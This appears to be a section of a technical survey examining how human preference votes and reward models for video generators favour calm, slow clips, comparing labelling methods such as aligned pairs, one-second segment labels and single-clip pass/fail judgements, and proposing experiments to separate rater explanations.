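*PhyMotion* (2026) tuned a generator to make human motion more physically plausible, and its dynamic degree fell by 35%. Three raters then judged the pacing of 250 clips from the original generator and 250 from the tuned version.

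| Judgement | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast or jittery | 10% | 4% |
| Normal | 88% | 87% |
| Too slow or not dynamic enough | 3% | 8% |

Raters noticed some loss of movement, but far less than you might expect from the fall in dynamic degree. Much of the lost movement may have been unwanted jitter. Or the raters may have accepted a slow walk as normal because they had no faster one to compare it with. Showing them each clip beside its untuned counterpart, made from the same prompt and random noise, would help distinguish these explanations. Raters preferred the tuned generator overall in a separate set of synchronised, side-by-side comparisons.

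None of the trials in this section varied the viewing conditions, so they cannot show whether looping, a minimum viewing time or side-by-side display helps people notice defects. The hold versions would be poor material for testing this, since 96% of votes already go to the original and a better interface could add at most four percentage points. Fan and colleagues' deformations would work better because only 5% to 38% of answers were correct, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

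Testing how reduced motion affects ordinary votes would require pairs that also differ in other ways. A developer could take a clip from one generator, make a smoothly slowed copy, and have separate groups of raters compare each version with the same clip from a second generator. If the full-speed version won 50% of its comparisons and the slowed one 40%, the reduced motion would have lowered the win rate by ten percentage points. Repeating the test with a different interface would show whether this effect depends on how raters watch the clips.

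## Preference labels and the generators trained on them

When developers train a generator on people's votes, faults in the votes can reappear in its clips. The best-documented result is a loss of movement. Developers say little about how their raters watched the clips, but their labels and training results give some indirect evidence.

### Votes for clean, slow clips

Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025), in *DenseDPO*, had a generator make two five-second clips for each of 30,000 prompts, starting each clip from its own random noise. Two annotators judged each pair, choosing the better clip or calling a tie based on the match with the prompt, visual quality and consistency over time. The amount of movement was not a criterion. A reviewer corrected mistakes. Only about 10,000 pairs had a winner, so roughly two thirds were ties.

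Two clips generated from independent noise often differ in layout and movement. One may be clean but nearly still, while the other shows the requested dance with a distorted arm. Wu and colleagues observed that annotators often chose the clean, slow clip, though they don't report how often. They also point to the votes behind VisionReward, another reward model, where preference correlated negatively with object movement and positively with smoothness.

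The team then trained the generator on the votes with DPO, which learns from labelled pairs without a reward model. The table shows dynamic degree, the percentage of clips the benchmark counts as moving, for two sets of prompts that call for a lot of motion.

| Training | MotionBench | VideoJAM-bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.69 | 84.16 |
| Further training on real videos, without votes | 84.93 | 83.25 |
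| Independent pairs, whole-clip votes | 72.55 | 80.25 |
| Aligned pairs, whole-clip votes | 79.95 | 84.69 |
| Aligned pairs, one-second segment labels | 84.73 | 85.38 |

After a video generator was trained on votes between independent clips, its visual quality, consistency and prompt matching all improved, but about one in nine of its MotionBench clips no longer counted as moving.

Generators can also lose movement without being trained on preference labels. According to *SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026), those that animate a starting image often do so after further training on real videos. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, however, that kind of training changed dynamic degree by only about one point, so the votes are the likelier cause of the loss there. The team had chosen real videos with plenty of movement, which may have helped keep that change small.

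### Pairs that share their motion

To stop calm clips from winning, Wu and colleagues made aligned pairs by mixing a real video with noise:

starting point = (1 − η) × real video + η × noise

They mixed different noise into the real video for each clip, with η, the share of noise, set between 0.65 and 0.8. The generator then removed the noise. At η = 0.75, the starting point is one quarter real video and three quarters noise, and a generator that normally takes 40 steps runs only the last 30. The early steps largely determine layout and movement, so skipping them preserves the movement of the real video. The later steps fill in details such as fingers and faces, which can differ between the two clips.

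The generator avoided about two thirds of the drop on MotionBench when it was trained on whole-clip votes on aligned pairs. But its visual quality and prompt matching were worse than with independent pairs, probably because the aligned clips were less varied.

About two thirds of the aligned pairs were also ties. Alignment makes two clips easier to compare but leaves fewer differences to find. Aligned pairs would suit in-place switching, although Wu and colleagues describe the annotators' criteria and not how they viewed the clips.

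### Labels on one-second segments

When annotators vote on whole clips, training can reinforce a defect. Suppose a dancer's hand melts two seconds into clip A, and her face warps four seconds into clip B. If the annotator prefers A, training makes all of A more likely, including the melting hand.

Wu and colleagues therefore split each clip into one-second segments and had annotators pick a winner or call a tie for each segment. In this example, training would favour B in the second segment and A in the fourth. Annotators labelled 10,000 of the aligned pairs this way. The generator trained on these labels produced videos with about as much motion as those from the untuned generator, and it roughly matched the visual quality and consistency of the generator trained on independent pairs.

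Labelling the segments of 10,000 pairs took about as long as voting on 30,000 whole pairs, so annotators spent about three times as long on each pair. With five segments per pair, each segment label took about 60% as long as a whole-clip vote. Any benefit of using short segments could therefore come from the extra time spent on each pair.

### What the segment labels suggest about viewing

More than 80% of pairs had a winner in at least one segment, while only about a third of whole-clip votes produced a winner. Annotators watching whole clips might have missed many differences, or the differences might have cancelled out, since more than 60% of pairs had segments won by each video.

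Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, 20 have no winning segment, 20 have segments won by one side only, and 60 have some segments won by each side. If annotators see every difference, they might call a tie on the 20 pairs with no winning segment and on 47 of the 60 mixed pairs. That gives 67 ties, about the rate that Wu and colleagues found, without anyone missing a defect.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether judging short segments led annotators to give better labels. They combined each pair's segment labels into a single majority vote and trained a generator on those votes. It scored 0.608 for consistency over time, close to the 0.602 of a generator trained on ordinary whole-clip votes. A generator trained on the separate segment labels scored 0.632. They conclude that the gain comes from training the generator on labels that show which second was better, and that viewing segments did not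 improve the annotators' judgements.

The test supports that conclusion for overall verdicts, but it provides little evidence about whether viewing segments helps annotators notice brief defects. If clip A has a melting hand in one second and is slightly sharper in two others, it wins the majority vote 2–1 even if every annotator saw the hand melt. The majority votes also came from only 10,000 pairs, some of which may have tied, so they may have matched the whole-clip votes with fewer usable labels.

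A more direct comparison is possible because the 10,000 pairs have both kinds of label. The researchers could select pairs that annotators called a tie as whole clips but where one side won a segment and lost none, then have someone check them for visible defects. Finding many would suggest that people miss defects when they watch the whole clip.

In a separate test of segment length, Wu and colleagues labelled 5,000 pairs for each setting. Consistency over time was 0.557 with two-second segments, 0.589 with one-second segments and 0.601 with half-second segments. Shorter segments also give more labels per clip, so the higher scores do not show that people judge them more accurately. Half-second segments cost twice as much to label as one-second segments, and the researchers suspect that half a second is too short to judge changes over time.

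Identity drift is hard to detect in short segments. If a collar widens by 12 pixels over five seconds, it widens by only about 2.4 pixels in each one-second segment, and an annotator who judges each segment alone may never compare the collar in the first segment with the collar in the last. Automatic scoring can miss drift for the same reason. For long videos, *KVPO* (2026) calculates a reward for each segment and averages them, so a face that changes slowly could score well in every segment.

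A second may also be too short to show a complete action. When Wu and colleagues used the general-purpose AI model GPT o3 as a judge, it had trouble with tennis and cartwheels, partly because the movement did not finish within a segment. It still agreed with human whole-clip votes more often when it judged segments and took a majority vote (71%) than when it judged five-second clips (53%, barely better than guessing). The majority-vote test shows no comparable benefit for human annotators.

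### How missed defects could weaken training

Wu and colleagues also reversed some of the segment labels at random before training, which allows a rough estimate of how much a low detection rate might matter. If raters notice a defect at rate d and otherwise guess, the share of wrong votes is (1 − d)/2. Reversing 20% of labels therefore corresponds to a detection rate of 60%, and reversing 40% to a rate of 20%.

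| Labels reversed | Equivalent detection rate | Visual quality | Consistency over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.376 | 0.632 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.368 | 0.602 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.250 | 0.556 |

The untuned generator scored 0.192 for visual quality and 0.354 for consistency. The detection rates were calculated as if all the original labels were correct, which they surely were not. Training still worked well with 20% wrong labels, but with 40% about two thirds of the gain in visual quality was lost. Training on only half of the labels, all unchanged, did less harm than training with 40% wrong labels, and gave a visual quality of 0.305.

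Real viewing errors are less random. If a small display hides fine flicker, raters will guess whenever flicker is the main difference between two videos but still judge deformed hands correctly. A generator trained on their labels could then improve on average without flickering less.

### Rewards that rise as movement falls

Training against a reward model can greatly amplify a bias toward stillness. Su and colleagues fitted a reward model to preference pairs, froze it, and tuned a generator to score higher on it. To save time, they had the reward model score the generator's partly denoised internal data instead of finished video.

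The team measured the results on 72 videos with automatic metrics and no human raters. The table converts their reported dynamic degree into numbers of clips.

| Training steps | Reward | Dynamic degree | Moving clips out of 72 | Subject consistency | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 49 | 96.35 | 67.91 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 39 | 97.04 | 67.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 20 | 97.59 | 64.23 |

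The loss of movement can explain the rise in subject consistency, even without a reduction in identity drift. Su and colleagues found that the untuned generator's static clips had an average consistency of 0.98, and its moving clips 0.95. If those averages stayed the same while the number of moving clips fell from 49 to 20, overall consistency would rise by 1.2 points, which matches the actual rise.

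In another run with a frozen reward model, dynamic degree was almost unchanged after 500 steps, but image quality fell to about 60. When the researchers kept updating the reward model during training, dynamic degree first rose to between 84 and 90, then collapsed to below 20. When a developer stops training can therefore matter as much as the labels. The researchers' final method also updates the reward model but ties the generator more closely to real videos. It kept dynamic degree between about 82 and 87 but somewhat reduced subject consistency.

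A reward can also favour still clips even if no rater prefers them. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* traces its model's static outputs to HPSv3, a model that scores visual quality. *KVPO* also averages HPSv3 scores to get its visual quality reward. An average of single-frame scores doesn't measure motion, so a clip that repeats one good picture of a dog can score as well as a clip of the dog running. Since fast movement tends to blur frames and deform limbs, a generator can raise this average by producing less motion.

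To counter this, the LongCat team added one reward for motion quality and another for prompt matching, and trained on a weighted sum of the three. For the motion reward, the team used VideoReward, the model by Liu and colleagues, after training it further on its own labels. The original model's motion-quality score had favoured frozen clips in the trial by Li, Gao and colleagues, so the extra labels may explain why the LongCat team got a different result.

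Wu and colleagues compared the overall scores of 10,000 clips with those of copies that each repeated a single frame. VisionReward scored the frozen copy higher about 70% of the time, while VideoReward did so less than 21% of the time. VideoReward's overall score averages its ratings for visual quality, motion and prompt matching, and a frozen clip may lose enough on prompt matching to offset its higher motion score. VisionReward learns how much weight to give each quality from overall human votes, so it can inherit the voters' preference for calm clips.

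### Judging one clip at a time

In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) replaced paired votes with pass-or-fail labels on single clips. They argue that raters disagree too often when two clips are about equally good. When five annotators labelled some clips both ways, they agreed 77.33% of the time on pass or fail and 54.67% of the time on comparisons.

Most of that gap comes from the number of possible answers. The agreement statistics imply that random answers in the same proportions would match about 55% of the time on pass-or-fail labels for single clips, but only 30% of the time on comparisons of pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.49 for single clips and 0.35 for pairs. Single-clip labels were still more consistent after this correction, but the experiment changed both the display and the question, so either could be the reason.

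The annotators judged deformity, physical plausibility and the match with the prompt. The deformity guidelines mention melting, flickering and unnatural morphing. None of the three labels directly measures whether there is enough movement. If the prompt describes a running dog and the dog stands still, the clip can pass on deformity and plausibility. An annotator could fail it for not matching the prompt, but Lian and colleagues tuned a generator on only the deformity and plausibility labels.

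After this tuning, VideoReward's motion-quality score rose from −0.10 to 0.33. Frozen clips can also raise this score, so the increase does not show that the clips kept their movement.

To train the reward model, the researchers paired passing clips with failing ones, even when the prompts differed, so a passing portrait could be paired with a failing somersault. If lively scenes fail more often, the reward model could learn to favour calm ones. Reward models trained on pairs from the same prompt were about equally accurate (76.77% against 76.74% on held-out clips), but accuracy does not measure how either kind of pairing would affect movement.

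Lian and colleagues also trained the reward model to give similar scores to any two clips that had passed. This stops a few clips from getting extreme scores that the generator could exploit. But as with mistaken ties, if a clip passed because its flicker was missed, this training would pull its score toward those of flawless clips.

### What reaches the reward model

Even when raters notice a defect, the reward model may not receive the frames that show it. Lian and colleagues tuned their generator on 32-frame clips at 8 frames per second and 480 × 480 pixels, but tested it on 91-frame clips at 18 frames per second and 640 × 640 pixels. Clips could therefore contain flicker of up to 4 Hz in training and 9 Hz in testing, so the reward could not penalise some of the flicker that viewers would see most easily.

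*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) uses a general-purpose vision-language model, rather than human votes, to judge clips. The model receives only ten evenly spaced frames from each 49-frame clip, which the researchers list as a limitation. If a flaw is equally likely to occur anywhere in the clip, those ten frames have about a 20% chance of including a one-frame flash and about a 60% chance of including part of a three-frame deformation.

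Sending more frames may not solve the problem. *Omni-Judge* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI model's ratings of clips from Sora 2 and Veo 3 with those of six doctoral students. The model was instructed to look for colour jitter, changes in brightness and frozen frames, but its ratings of video quality had almost no correlation with the students' (0.02 for Sora 2 and −0.04 for Veo 3).

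When the researchers then varied the number of frames, the better version of the judge agreed most with people at only 3 frames per second, with correlations of 0.13 for Sora 2 and 0.05 for Veo 3. Higher frame rates did not steadily improve agreement. Liang and colleagues suggest that the model's training at low frame rates left it unable to use small differences between neighbouring frames. The students' ratings averaged 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5, so there was also little variation for any judge to predict.

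A mismatch between what raters see and what the reward model receives could itself reduce motion in generated videos. Suppose clips with more movement flicker more often, and raters vote against the flicker. If the reward model's frames show the movement but not the flicker, the model can predict the votes by penalising movement. Better viewing conditions for raters would then strengthen this penalty, unless the reward model also received enough frames to detect the flicker. No published experiment seems to have tested this.

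### Two explanations for the preference for calm clips

Raters may choose a calm clip because they do not notice that movement is missing, or because they notice but mind the artefacts in the livelier clip more.

The second explanation seems more likely when one clip is nearly still and the other is clearly moving, because people can see in the livelier clip what the still one lacks. In their final evaluation, Wu and colleagues asked people to compare the generator trained on segment labels with the one trained on independent pairs. People preferred the first for its amount of movement and rated the two about equally on other qualities. So they could see the difference in movement when asked about it, although the question may have drawn their attention to it.

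The 96% preference for unsuppressed motion in the trial by Li, Gao and colleagues also fits the second explanation, because the livelier clips had no extra artefacts. But the raters may have been voting against stutter.

Raters may be more likely to miss a loss of movement when it is small or when they have no livelier clip for comparison. This could explain why raters found the pacing of most *PhyMotion* clips normal after tuning, although the lost movement could also have been unwanted jitter.

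Raters may also notice the missing movement and consider it irrelevant. The criteria in Wu and colleagues' experiment covered prompt matching, visual quality and consistency, and a nearly still clip can do well on the last two. A rater who followed these criteria carefully might choose such a clip without personally preferring it.

A developer could separate the two main explanations by changing the questions or the clips.

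| Test | If raters overlook the missing movement | If they notice but mind artefacts more |
|---|---|---|
| After the vote, ask which clip moved more | Many who chose the calm clip cannot say | Most answer correctly |
| Use a lively clip without artefacts | Votes split about evenly | The lively clip wins |
| Shrink both clips until the artefacts disappear | Votes move toward an even split | The lively clip wins |

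The question about movement should come after the vote, because asking it first would tell raters what to look for. But once they have answered it, they may look for movement in every later pair. Each rater could therefore answer it once, at the end of the session, with the last pair paused on screen.

The effect of extra viewings would be harder to interpret. If the lively clip gains votes when people watch the pair again, they probably overlooked the other clip's stillness the first time. If it loses votes, they may have found more of its artefacts, which could happen under either explanation.

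To test the instructions, a developer could give two groups the same pairs and tell only one group that the amount of movement matters. If both groups can identify the stiller clip but the instructed group chooses it less often, the original question contributed to the preference for stiller clips. Changing that question would take much less work than making aligned pairs, but raters might then reward movement that the prompt never requested. The test should therefore include prompts such as "a woman sits still and reads", where the stiller clip is the right choice.
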